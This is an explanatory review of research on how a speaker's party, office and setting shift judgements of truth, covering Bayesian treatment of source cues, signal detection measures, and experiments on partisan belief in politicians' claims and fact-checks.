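# How a speaker's party, role and setting affect judgements of truth by people and by automated fact-checkers

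## What is a speaker cue, and when is relying on one a bias?

Fact-checking means comparing a public claim with the evidence and publishing a verdict on whether it is true. Journalists, volunteers on social media and now computer programs do this, and ordinary listeners make the same kind of judgement less formally. Nearly all of them have information about who made the claim, and researchers in psychology, political science and computer science have asked how much that information changes the verdict and whether it should.

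On April 26, 2026, Tim Scott wrote on the social network X that the "Secret Service remains unpaid". Congress had not funded the department to which the agency belongs, but the agents were getting their wages. *Despite a partial government shutdown, Secret Service personnel are receiving paychecks* (Jacobson, 2026) explains that President Trump had signed an order on April 3 that moved money from another law into the department's payroll. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rated the statement False. In the record of this fact-check, the claim is that Secret Service agents were not being paid, the speaker is Scott, his party is Republican, his office is US senator for South Carolina, the setting is a post on X, and the verdict is False.

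A speaker cue is any information about who made a claim, such as the person's name, party, office, job or record of past ratings. Datasets built from such records store these details as speaker metadata. The setting is where and how the person made the claim. For example, PolitiFact's page about Congress lists claims from a Senate hearing, an advertisement, an X post, a podcast, an interview and an email.

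PolitiFact's verdicts fall on a scale of six, which Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, defined roughly as follows.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores facts that would change the impression |
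| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

In an earlier version of the scale, Adair called the fourth rating "Barely True", which matters when comparing old records with new ones. Choosing one of the middle ratings also takes more than checking facts, because someone has to decide which omissions were important.

The same week, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, told a Senate committee that a Republican law had already thrown 15 million Americans off their healthcare. Sherman (2026), in *Bernie Sanders said the GOP bill removed 15 million Americans from healthcare*, found that official forecasters expected the law to add 10 million people to the uninsured by 2034, and that about 4 million more stood to lose cover for a separate reason. Enrolment in plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health law, had so far dropped by about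 1 million. Sanders's claim was rated Mostly False. Because the two senators' claims and the evidence for them differ, these records can't show whether Scott's party, or his choice to post on X rather than speak at a hearing, contributed to his lower rating.

Under Adair's principles, checkers should look at the remarks around a claim and the question that prompted it, because the speaker and setting sometimes determine what the words mean. "We cut taxes" is a different claim when a governor says it than when a president does. In such cases the speaker and setting are part of the claim. They become a cue only when a judge who already knows what the claim means uses them to guess whether it is true.

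### When a cue is evidence

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that relying on the source of a claim can be reasonable. A patient who accepts a doctor's advice without reading the medical literature is not making a mistake, because what a competent and honest person asserts is more likely to be true. A long tradition in the study of argument instead treats any appeal to the source as a fallacy, calling an attack on the speaker *ad hominem* and reliance on the speaker's standing an appeal to authority.

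Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a size on this. Take two speakers. Claims of this kind from speaker A turn out right 70 per cent of the time and from speaker B 40 per cent, so before looking at any evidence a listener should give A's claim a probability of 0.7 and B's 0.4. These starting points are the priors. Written as odds (the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false), they are 7 to 3 and 2 to 3. The listener then finds a document that would be three times likelier to exist if the claim were true than if it were false. That number, the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds:

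posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A's odds become 7 to 1 and B's become 2 to 1.

| | No evidence | Evidence 3 times likelier if true | Evidence 30 times likelier if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker A | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.986 |
| Speaker B | 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.952 |
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.208 | 0.034 |

So an ideal listener who calls a claim true at a probability of 0.8 or more would accept the claim from A but reject the same claim from B when the evidence is weaker. With the stronger evidence, the listener would accept it from both speakers. A cue should matter less as evidence accumulates, and if a judge's verdicts still depend heavily on the speaker when the documents are conclusive, the judge is making a mistake.

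The difference need not shrink steadily, though. If the listener distrusts both speakers, with priors of 0.2 and 0.05, the weaker evidence widens the difference from 0.15 to 0.29 before stronger evidence narrows it. The ratio between the two speakers' odds stays the same, but the probabilities converge because both approach 1.

The value of a speaker's party as evidence depends on the claim. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) presents a Bayesian model in which political sources vary in expertise, degree of bias and direction of bias. In the model, an impartial expert reports the truth and an impartial non-expert guesses. A completely biased source calls every congenial claim true and every uncongenial claim false, so its support for a congenial claim carries no information. The model also accounts for an old finding in persuasion research that people are more convincing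 when they speak against their own side's interest. For example, a Republican senator's praise for a Democratic programme is stronger evidence than a Republican senator's attack on it. Giving each speaker a single number, as in the example above, is therefore a simplification, since B might deserve 0.3 on claims that flatter B's party and 0.8 on claims that embarrass it.

### How the use of a cue goes wrong

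A listener can calculate correctly and still reach the wrong answer by starting from a wrong estimate of how often a speaker is right. If B is right as often as A, a listener who assumes 0.4 will end at 0.667 on the weaker evidence, when the right answer is 0.875. The error is very small on the stronger evidence, so a false reputation distorts judgement most when evidence is weak. Wrong estimates seem to be common in politics. In both of the British experiments in *Would I lie to you?*, participants thought that politicians from the opposing party made a greater share of inaccurate statements, which cannot be true for supporters of both parties.

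A prior can be accurate and still carry too much weight. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people even starting odds and then one signal at a time, at 16 strengths. People reacted too much to weak signals, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and too little to strong ones. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at signals that were right 64 per cent of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The same pattern turned up in sports betting and in stock option prices. If the fitted curve carries over to a task like this one, people would treat evidence with a true ratio of 30 as if the ratio were about 9. Speakers A and B would then finish at roughly 0.96 and 0.86, a gap three times as large as it should be. A party label is often a weak signal itself, so the experiment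 also gives some reason to expect people to overreact to it.

A subtler error is to count the speaker's record twice, first to decide what an ambiguous document means and then again as the prior that the document updates. This squares the prior odds. For B on the weaker evidence, the result is 0.571 instead of the correct 0.667; for A, it is 0.942 instead of 0.875. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, worked out where this leads over time. In their example, two people start with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 that a proposition is true and see the same signals, half of them ambiguous. Each reads an ambiguous signal as support for whatever currently looks likelier, and remembers only that reading. After the first clear signal in favour, their probabilities are 6/7 and 2/5. The next signal is ambiguous and should move neither of them,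 but they go to 12/13 and 1/4. By the eighth step they are at 96/97 and 1/7.

Fryer and colleagues then asked more than 600 people to read research summaries on climate change and the death penalty. Prior belief predicted how people interpreted the summaries, and over half the sample moved further from the average opinion on at least one topic. They concede that no such experiment can strictly rule out Bayesian reasoning, since participants may hold richer background beliefs than anyone measured. In *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton found a similar error in a simpler problem, where people had to decide which of two causes had produced an effect and then revise their opinion of each cause. A fact-checker could make this kind of error by rating a doubtful claim False because the speaker has a poor record, then adding that rating to the record.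 The speaker's next doubtful claim would be judged against a worse record, even though the checker had learned nothing new.

### Discernment and threshold

Two judges can disagree about a speaker's claims because one is better at telling true from false, or because one is more reluctant to call any claim true. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, measures these differences separately. Gawronski, Ng and Luke apply it to political statements in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*. A hit is a true claim that the judge calls true, and a false alarm is a false claim that the judge calls true.

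| | Hits (of 100 true claims) | False alarms (of 100 false claims) | Correct verdicts (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 84 | 50 | 134 |
| Strict judge | 50 | 16 | 134 |

The theory measures discernment as *d′* = *z*(H) − *z*(FA), where H and FA are the rates of hits and false alarms. The function *z* turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, so 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 about −1. Both judges have a *d′* of 1, which means they are equally good at the task. The theory measures threshold as *c* = −0.5 × [*z*(H) + *z*(FA)], which is −0.5 for the lenient judge and +0.5 for the strict one. The lenient judge more often accepts false statements, while the strict one more often rejects true ones.

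Gawronski and colleagues define partisan bias as being lenient with claims from one's own side and strict with claims from the other. In four experiments with 2,423 participants, they found a strong partisan bias that was unrelated to how discerning people were overall. The statements were shown without a source, so participants were responding to the political slant of the content and not to a speaker. Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled studies of news headlines in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* and found a similar split, using average ratings instead of *d′* and *c*. Whether a headline suited readers' politics made no significant difference to discernment, but readers were considerably more sceptical of headlines that did not suit their politics.

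A listener can use different thresholds for two speakers without being biased, as the ideal listener in the earlier example does. Someone with a *d′* of 1 who wants to make as few errors as possible should set *c* at about −0.85 for speaker A and +0.41 for speaker B, because A is right more often. If better evidence raises *d′* to 3, the best settings move to about −0.28 and +0.14. A difference in threshold is a bias when it is larger than the speakers' real records and the quality of the evidence justify, and most experiments do not measure that.

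An uneven threshold alone also doesn't show what caused it. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, describe two rival explanations: people protect beliefs they cherish, or they reason more or less properly from strong priors. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) offers a way to tell these apart. Its model adds a third term to the prior and the evidence, for what the person would like to be true. This term has zero weight for someone who strictly follows Bayes' rule. The test is to send people a message that contains no information about whether its source is honest. A Bayesian's trust in the source does not change, whereas a motivated reasoner trusts the source more when the message is welcome.

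### Cue effect, partisan gap and rating gap

Arguments about political bias in fact-checking often run together quantities that need different studies.

The cue effect is the change in verdict that comes from changing only the speaker cue or the setting, not the words. Measuring it requires an experiment in which researchers show the same statement to randomly chosen groups under different names, or with and without a name. *Processing political misinformation* reports one such experiment, which used statements by Donald Trump before his first election to test the influence of source credibility. These experiments are easier to run on software, because the same program can judge every version of a claim with no memory of the others. Such a test is called a label swap, and the share of claims whose verdict changes is the flip rate.

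The partisan gap is the difference in how true the same statement seems to supporters and opponents of the speaker's party. Surveys can measure this gap, but researchers cannot assign people a party at random, and the two groups may disagree about the content before they hear who said it. The registered report *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found that people believed statements more when the content matched their politics, whether or not the statements were true. Suppose supporters rate an unsigned statement at 60 out of 100 and opponents rate it at 45, and that adding the politician's name changes the ratings to 70 and 30. The partisan gap is then 40 points. The name accounts for 25 of those points, because its cue effect is +10 among supporters and −15 among opponents. The other 15 points were there before the name was added.

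The rating gap is the difference in average verdicts between two parties' speakers, whatever its cause. It turns up often in political argument, probably because anyone can compute it from an archive, but it is the hardest of these numbers to interpret. It combines real differences in accuracy, any effect of speaker cues on the checkers, and the choice of what to check. PolitiFact says it checks inaccurate statements, not parties, which its critics dispute, but its selection is deliberately uneven. PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* states that "we more often fact-check the party that holds power", along with people who repeatedly mislead, and that staff look for statements that sound wrong.

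The way checkers select claims can by itself produce a large gap between the parties' ratings. Suppose both parties' speakers get one checkable claim in five wrong. Checkers sample the first party's claims at random but pick the second party's because they sound suspicious, and half of those turn out to be false. The archive will show 20 per cent false for one party and 50 per cent for the other, though the speakers are equally accurate and every verdict is correct. For the same reason, PolitiFact's Congress page, where 383 of 635 ratings fall in the lowest three categories, can't be used to estimate how often members of Congress are wrong. The page also includes ratings of social media posts about members, not just of members' own claims.

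To find out whether one party's speakers are less accurate, researchers would have to draw claims at random from both parties and give them to checkers who did not know the source. Hiding the source is hard, because a phrase like "the radical left" or "tax cuts for billionaires" reveals the speaker's party even with the name removed.

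## How much does a speaker's party change what people judge true?

Woon (2017), in *Political Lie Detection*, measured the cue effect with 70 real statements by 28 American politicians. He took them from PolitiFact, half of the statements by Democrats and half by Republicans, and used PolitiFact's six ratings as his measure of truth. All the statements concern policy, and he left out personal attacks, claims about the speaker's own life and anything that mentions a party or a candidate, because these reveal who is speaking. One statement, which PolitiFact rated True, is Hillary Clinton's claim that the top hedge fund managers make more than all of America's kindergarten teachers combined. Another, rated Pants on Fire, is the claim by Peter King, a Republican congressman, that nobody suffered lasting injuries from the CIA's interrogation programme.

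### Putting names on real statements

Woon ran the experiment in three waves, with 184 people in June 2016, 221 in the spring of 2017 and 791 in October 2017. He recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. Each person judged 20 statements. In the first two waves, everyone judged the same 20 statements and could answer "true", "false" or "I'm not sure". In the third wave, each person judged 20 statements from a new pool of 50 and answered on a seven-point scale.

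Some people saw only the statement, while others also saw the speaker's name, party and office. In the second and third waves, another group had to guess the speaker's party and name before judging the statement. Every name Woon gave was the real speaker's, so his experiment can't show how people would have judged Clinton's claim if they had thought it was Donald Trump's.

He describes the answers with a straight line:

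P = α + βT

T is how true a statement is according to PolitiFact, from −1 for Pants on Fire to 1 for True. P is how true people think it is, negative for false and positive for true. The slope, β, is how much more people believe a statement as it gets truer, and a slope of zero would mean that they can't tell truth from falsehood. The intercept, α, is how much people believe a statement in the middle of PolitiFact's scale, where T is 0.

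Naming the speaker could change either α, which is roughly the threshold for judging a claim true, or the slope β, which is roughly how well people tell true claims from false ones. If only α changes, the speaker's supporters become more lenient and opponents become stricter, but both groups still rank true claims above false ones as well as they did before. If the slope flattens, people are relying on the name in place of what they know about the subject.

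People were much better at recognising true statements than false ones. When PolitiFact had rated a statement Half True or higher, 58.5 per cent of answers were "true" and 23.7 per cent were "false". Answers on the remaining statements split almost evenly, with 40.8 per cent "false" and 39.6 per cent "true". Average belief still rose with PolitiFact's rating in every wave, even though individuals made many mistakes.

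Partisans disagreed about the statements before they knew who had made them, and learning the speakers' names made them disagree much more. The table gives the partisan gap in each wave.

| Wave | Answer scale | Gap without names | Added by naming | Gap with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | −1 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Spring 2017 | −1 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| October 2017 | −3 to 3 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.94 |

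Woon's text gives the third wave's gap without names as 0.59, but his coefficients (0.26 for the speaker's party and −0.09 for the other party) make it 0.35. The 0.59 is the amount that naming added, and it seems to have been used for both figures by mistake. The third wave's answer scale was three times as wide as the earlier ones. Names widened the gap by 13 per cent of the scale's width in each of the first two waves and by about 10 per cent in the third, so their effect was no bigger that year. In every wave, the name raised belief among the speaker's own party more than it lowered belief among the other party.

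Woon concludes that speakers' names polarise people but do little to reduce their ability to tell true from false. This fits the first two waves, where the changes in slope were small and not statistically significant. The third wave, which had the most people and the most statements, supports it less well. His coefficients for that wave imply the following average judgements, on the scale from −3 to 3.

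| Who is judging | Pants on Fire, no name | Pants on Fire, named | True, no name | True, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's party | −0.15 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Other party | −0.78 | −0.66 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

With the name attached, people in the speaker's own party went from slightly doubting ridiculous claims to leaning towards believing them. People in the other party still rejected the ridiculous claims, but their belief in the true ones fell by more than half. In both parties, the gap between belief in true and ridiculous claims shrank by about a third. These figures are predictions that add up several coefficients, some of them imprecise, so the exact values are uncertain.

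In that analysis, Woon counted people who only lean towards a party as independents. His appendix has a version that counts them as partisans, and in it only partisans became less discerning when the speaker was named. The slope barely changed for the remaining independents (0.55 without the name and 0.56 with it), but it fell from 0.59 to 0.36 for the speaker's party and from 0.85 to 0.53 for the other party. Only the other party's fall differs significantly from the change among independents.

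One possible reason is that partisans stop examining a claim once they know where it comes from. PsyPost's *How unexpected news angles help partisan readers spot misinformation* (2026) describes an experiment on news outlets with a similar result. When a story matched the outlet's usual politics, partisan readers put in little effort, assumed the information was correct and missed its false claims. They did better when the story went against what they expected from the outlet.

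Woon also looked separately at the four speakers who divided the parties most, Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, who made about half of the statements. People from the other party followed the truth less closely when judging claims by these four than claims by lesser-known politicians. Woon takes this as evidence that highly polarising speakers can weaken the effect of truth on people's judgements. But the same difference appeared among opponents who saw no names, and people were no better at guessing who had made these statements than the others, so the names can't have caused it. These statements may have been harder to judge. Independents did follow the truth somewhat less closely when they saw one of the four names, which is better evidence for Woon's view. He had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

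### Claims by Donald Trump

The experiment in *Processing political misinformation* used statements from one speaker, Donald Trump. In November 2015, when he was one of 14 candidates for the Republican nomination, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues asked 1,776 Americans to rate their belief in four true and four false statements from his campaign, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Some people read the statements with his name ("Donald Trump said that vaccines cause autism") and others read them without it ("Vaccines cause autism"). The researchers separated Republicans who were likely to vote for Trump from those who were not, which few studies of this kind do.

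Trump's supporters believed both his true and his false claims more when the claims were attributed to him, and Democrats believed both less. According to the rounded scores in MIT News' *The power of perceptions*, the attribution raised Republicans' belief in the false statements from about 4.5 to about 6 and lowered Democrats' belief in the true ones from about 7 to about 6. Democrats gave lower scores even to some true statements that suited them, such as Trump's claim that the Iraq war cost $2 trillion.

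Among Republicans who did not support Trump, unlike those who did, his name made no difference to belief in the false claims and reduced belief in the true ones. Sharing a party with the speaker was therefore not enough to make people more lenient, and their opinion of him also mattered. Woon similarly found that people who felt more warmly towards a politician believed that politician's statements more, even after he allowed for party, and that the link was stronger when people saw the name. In his third wave, however, he asked about feelings after people had judged the statements, so the judgements might have affected the feelings.

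The effect of Trump's name was smaller than the existing differences between the groups. The groups' differing reactions to the name had an effect size of 0.04 for the false statements (partial eta squared, where 0 means no effect), compared with 0.13 for the overall difference in belief between the groups.

Swire and colleagues then told everyone which statements were true and which were false, with a short explanation that cited a non-partisan source. All the groups changed their minds substantially, including Trump's supporters. A week later, their beliefs had partly reverted, though they still believed the false claims less than at the start. By then, whatever their politics, people who had seen the claims attributed to Trump were less accurate than people who had seen them without attribution.

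After a week, Trump's name also had the opposite effect on some judgements. His supporters believed his true claims less when his name was attached, and Democrats believed his false claims more. The researchers suggest that people knew they were biased about Trump and overcorrected. That is possible, but the researchers had not predicted the reversal, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

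Correcting Trump's false claims hardly affected how likely his supporters were to vote for him, even though they accepted that he had been wrong. How much they changed their beliefs did not predict any change in their voting intentions. In a second experiment, in July 2016, Swire and colleagues gave 960 people corrections that came from Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan fact-checking website. The source of the correction made little difference. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting for Trump fell by 0.21 on a ten-point scale, while the likelihood among Republicans who had not supported him rose by 0.44.

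Participants in these experiments saw equal numbers of true and false claims, and the researchers note that the true claims may have offset the false ones. In *Would I lie to you?*, Prike and colleagues addressed this in Britain by showing some people a balanced set of statements and others a mostly inaccurate set. They also used pairs of politicians who differed either in party or in their position on Brexit. Fact-checks again raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones, and party mattered more than position on Brexit.

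### The gap before anyone is named

Partisans in Woon's experiment disagreed even about statements shown without the speaker's name. Perhaps they recognised the speakers, but the people Woon asked to guess named the right one only 21 per cent of the time on average. A majority identified the speaker for just six of the 70 statements, five by Trump and one by Sanders. They did somewhat better with the party, which they guessed correctly 56 per cent of the time.

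Woon used these guesses to measure how Democratic or Republican each statement sounded. Including that measure in his analysis largely removed the gap between partisans who saw no names, but hardly changed the effect of naming the speaker. So people seem to react separately to the political slant of the words and to the name. *A political spectrograph* (2026) fits with this, suggesting that the words alone convey most of a statement's politics. Its survey randomly added a phrase such as "A Democrat says" to political statements, which made little difference to how left-wing or right-wing people thought they were. However, the survey asked about ideology, not truth.

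The slope also fell in Woon's new analysis, from 0.49 to 0.39 in the second wave and from 0.74 to 0.56 in the third. In his sample, PolitiFact tended to give better ratings to statements that sounded Democratic, and people also believed those statements more. Part of what looked like an ability to detect truth was therefore a tendency to believe Democratic-sounding statements. If PolitiFact's verdicts were biased towards one party, Woon's measure of truth would have the same bias.

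Most research on partisan bias and misinformation, including the experiments by Gawronski and colleagues, is about this reaction to slant. The bias they found was stronger in more confident people and predicted belief in false statements better than a lack of discernment did. Gawronski told PsyPost that the bias seems to come from overconfidence and people's failure to recognise the limits of their knowledge. If he is right, many partisans may sincerely trust what they think they know, without consciously defending their side.

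Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When Politics Trumps Truth*, directly compared the effects of slant and truth on whether people believed news headlines. In early 2020 they asked 1,808 Americans to rate how likely various headlines were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight of the headlines were about Trump, half favourable to him and half unfavourable. Each half included both real headlines and ones the researchers had invented, which ranged from plausible to outlandish.

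In the larger of the two samples, people rated headlines that suited their view of Trump 1.17 points higher than headlines that did not, and real headlines 0.51 points higher than fake ones. On average, a fake headline that suited them scored 0.65 points higher than a real one that didn't. *Troubling study shows "politics can trump truth" to a surprising degree* (Dolan, 2024) reports the researchers' estimate that a headline's political slant had between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much effect on ratings as its truth.

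Neither education nor reasoning skill protected people from political bias. Those who scored high on a test of reflective thinking were, if anything, slightly more likely to put politics before truth. Political slant affected judgements of real headlines more than judgements of fake ones (1.27 points against 1.07), which means that people's tendency to reject true news they disliked was a bigger problem than their tendency to believe false news they liked.

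The ratio of 1.4 to 2.2 depends heavily on the headlines. If the researchers had used only outlandish fakes, truth would have counted for more. All of the political headlines were about Trump, so slant probably mattered more than usual. The balance was different for Woon's statements. In his third wave, which showed speakers' names, belief was 0.74 points higher for a true claim than for a ridiculous one among the speaker's party, and 1.04 points higher among the other party. The partisan gap was 0.94, so party and truth mattered about equally. In his first wave, which didn't show names, truth mattered much more than party.

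Neither Gawronski's nor Schwalbe's team tested a speaker cue. Changing a headline from favourable to unfavourable changes its words and what people already know about the claim. Their results should therefore be compared with the gaps Woon found before he named anyone, not with the effect of adding names. Pfänder and Altay found that participants were about as discerning and sceptical in studies that displayed the source of each news item as in studies that did not. But they were comparing separate studies with different headlines and participants, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of the source.

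### Why a name moves people

Partisans may disagree about unsigned statements because they know different facts. Differences in knowledge can't explain the cue effect, though, because researchers decide at random who sees the speaker's name. On average, people who see it know as much about hedge funds or vaccines as people who don't. The effect must come from what people believe about the speaker, what they want to be true, or what they choose to say in a survey.

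Beliefs about the speaker can be rational. Swire and colleagues acknowledge that Democrats who discounted Trump's claims may have been sensibly relying on their experience of how often he was wrong. Young and de‐Wit defend supporters on similar grounds. People have usually agreed with their own party's leader more often than with the other party's, and in the Bias-and-Expertise Model this experience leads them to see their own leader as less biased and to give more weight to what that leader says. Two people with different experiences can therefore disagree more after learning who the speaker is, even if both follow Bayes' rule.

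Woon's line can't tell this kind of reasoning from wishful thinking. In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Someone who trusts a speaker's reputation starts with a higher prior, which adds the same amount to their belief in every claim by that speaker, true or false. Someone who simply wants the speaker to be right also adds a fixed amount to every claim. Both have a higher α and, in the simplest case, an unchanged β, because they still give the evidence its full weight. The flatter slope in Woon's third wave therefore fits neither of them very well. It looks more like the inattention found in the experiment on news outlets.

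To separate motives from beliefs, researchers have to assign people to a side they have no history with. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, did this in two experiments with 1,411 American adults. Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* explains that participants took a bogus personality test and then learned that they belonged to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, though the researchers had assigned them at random. They then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece".

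People accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily than statements that flattered the other team. The teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand, and the result of a personality test has no bearing on how many Nobel Prizes Spain has won, so different prior beliefs can't explain this. This is the best evidence so far that wanting something to be true can by itself change people's judgements of truth. It doesn't measure how much of the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans comes from motives, because real partisans have different histories as well as different loyalties. The experiment also varied whom a statement flattered, not who said it.

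In an experiment on solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it), reported in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2025), sharing a party with the messenger raised trust in that messenger from 3.04 to 4.07 among Republicans and from 4.51 to 5.77 among Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 10. Support for geoengineering rose by only about 0.4 points in both groups. People evidently don't accept everything they hear from someone they trust, and surveys of trust in politicians may overstate how far those politicians can change minds.

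Some of the people in these experiments may not mean what they say. In an anonymous survey, people can call an opponent's claim false without penalty, and researchers call such insincere answers partisan cheerleading. Woon cites two 2015 studies, by Bullock and colleagues and by Prior and colleagues, which suggest that cheerleading accounts for some of the factual disagreement found in surveys. Prior's team tested the idea by giving people incentives for accuracy. Woon paid participants a fixed fee regardless of accuracy, as did Swire and colleagues in their first experiment, so cheerleading did not reduce their pay. Team Spain's members could also have been playing along.

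Cheerleading probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though. Trump's supporters lowered their belief in his false claims when they saw the evidence. Someone who only wanted to cheer for him would have had no reason to do that. Woon also had everyone identify each statement's subject before judging it, so that they would think about the content first, and the names still had an effect.

For real politicians, the evidence doesn't show how much of the cue effect is reasonable inference, how much is motivation and how much is pretence. To separate these, an experiment would have to measure how honest people thought each speaker was, randomly vary whether the speaker's name appeared, and pay some participants for accuracy. If the cue effect shrank with payment, some of it was pretence. If the remaining effect matched people's estimates of the speaker's honesty, they were reasoning consistently,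 though their estimates might be wrong.

### Calling a claim false, calling it a lie and excusing it

Voters can accept that a claim is false and still disagree about whether the politician lied or did anything wrong. *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why* (Galak and Critcher, 2023) treated these judgements separately. In its first four studies, 1,839 people read what looked like an *Albuquerque Journal* article about Steve Wooley, an invented figure presented to most of them as a New Mexico state politician. The article described him as a Democrat or a Republican and reported that he had made a false claim about immigration, the minimum wage or school vouchers. It cited evidence against the claim and said he had not returned the newspaper's calls.

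Participants rated, from −3 to 3, how likely the claim was to be true, how likely Wooley was to believe it, and how justified he was in making it. The researchers compared people who were equally far to the left and right of neutral. Averaged over the two parties, people on Wooley's side rated the claim about 1.2 points more likely to be true than people on the other side did. After adjusting for ratings of truth, they rated him about 0.3 points more likely to believe it. After adjusting for ratings of both truth and belief, they rated him about 0.7 points more justified in making it.

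Even people who agreed about whether the claim was true and whether Wooley believed it disagreed about whether he should have said it, so some of the leniency did not come from different views of the facts. The largest difference was in whether people thought the claim was true, even though a newspaper had just presented evidence that it was false. But in the article, Wooley also argued for or against the policy depending on his party. The 1.2-point difference therefore combines the effects of his party label and the position he defended, and overstates the effect of the label alone.

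In later studies, Galak and Critcher found that partisans were most lenient about falsehoods that served their party's policies. Partisans were less forgiving when a politician invented something about his own past or when a falsehood was meant to stop eligible people from voting, so simple loyalty doesn't explain the leniency either. Falsehoods about policy seemed to persuade partisans that their own side, at least, could trust the politician.

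In PsyPost's *When facts don't matter*, one of the researchers on another project describes how voters justify such allowances. Voters in both parties cared more about what the researchers call "moral truth" when judging a politician they liked, and held one they disliked to a stricter standard of factual accuracy. A supporter who defends a false statement this way may know it is false, which researchers would miss if they asked only whether the politician was right to say it.

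Party has much less effect on whether people call something a lie. Reins and Wiegmann (2024), in *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, described fictional politicians who deliberately misled the public on subjects with no strong party slant, such as unemployment. Some stated a falsehood outright, while others implied one by saying something literally true, as Bill Clinton did when he was asked about his past with Monica Lewinsky and said that there "is not" a sexual relationship. Across two experiments with 1,040 Democrats and Republicans, people were slightly more willing to say that a politician had lied when he belonged to the other party, but they mostly agreed that politicians of both parties had lied.

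These results are compatible with Galak and Critcher's. Reins and Wiegmann's participants knew that the claim was false and that the politician meant to deceive, so they could learn little more from a party label. Wooley's audience had to decide whether to believe a newspaper, and his claims concerned policies on which the parties disagree. Party probably matters most when the facts are in doubt and the subject already divides people. Well-known politicians might also produce larger effects than the fictional ones in these experiments.

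Reins and Wiegmann also asked people to predict how others would answer. Democrats and Republicans each expected the other party's supporters to be far more partisan than they were. For claims that only implied a falsehood, Democrats predicted that Republicans' judgements of the two parties' politicians would differ by 2.4 standard deviations, but the real difference was small. People also overestimated the bias of their own party's supporters.

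## Do a speaker's office and the setting change belief?

In most of the experiments on party, people read a politician's claim as a sentence on a screen. Voters usually come across such claims in a speech, an interview, a debate or an advertisement, and these settings differ in ways that could affect belief. People may read the words, hear them, or see the speaker as well. An interviewer or an opponent may be there to challenge the speaker. Audiences may expect more honesty from a witness under oath than from a candidate at a rally. Politicians also make different kinds of claims in different settings, so it is very hard to tell from a simple comparison whether a difference in belief comes from the setting or the claims.

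### Belief as the default

Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, predicts that an interviewer should affect whether people believe a speaker. According to the theory, people passively accept what others tell them, without considering whether it is true, until something makes them suspicious. *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News* explains that Levine distinguishes this passive acceptance from truth bias, a tendency to answer "true" too often when actively judging a statement. Someone half-listening to a convention speech is accepting claims passively, whereas a study participant asked for a verdict is actively judging them. Experiments that ask for verdicts could therefore underestimate how much people believe in ordinary life, because the question may make participants suspicious.

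People lean towards belief even when they are actively judging whether someone is lying. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a review by Bond and DePaulo of more than 200 studies, in which people without special training recognised 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies. Overall, they were right 54 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance. Treating the truths as true claims and the lies as false ones gives a hit rate of 0.61 and a false alarm rate of 0.53. Discernment (*d′*) is then only about 0.2, and the threshold (*c*) is about −0.18, which is lenient.

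Levine argues that the default is sensible because lies are rare and a few prolific liars tell most of them. Someone who believes every statement will be right half the time in an experiment where half the statements are lies, but 95 per cent of the time where 95 per cent of statements are honest. Participants in these studies judge whether a speaker is lying, while a fact-checker judges whether a claim is accurate. A politician who sincerely repeats a wrong figure is not lying, but the claim is still inaccurate.

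### When an interviewer makes an accusation

Clementson and Xie (2020), in *Effects of partisan bias on perceptions of evasion*, tested whether a journalist can trigger suspicion. They showed a real news interview to 125 Democrats and 125 Republicans. Some participants saw a Fox News journalist interview a liberal, and others saw a CNN journalist interview a conservative. The journalist either accused the interviewee of deception or did not. As predicted, viewers first became suspicious and then saw deception in what the interviewee said. Their reactions also depended on whether the interviewee was on their own side, but were much the same whether or not the accusation came from their side's network.

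This experiment varies the questioner's behavior, which is part of the setting, but every version has a questioner. Fox always interviewed the liberal and CNN the conservative, so the effects of the network and the interviewee are hard to separate. Clementson and Xie randomly assigned the accusation but not the suspicion, so the order of the steps depends on a statistical model.

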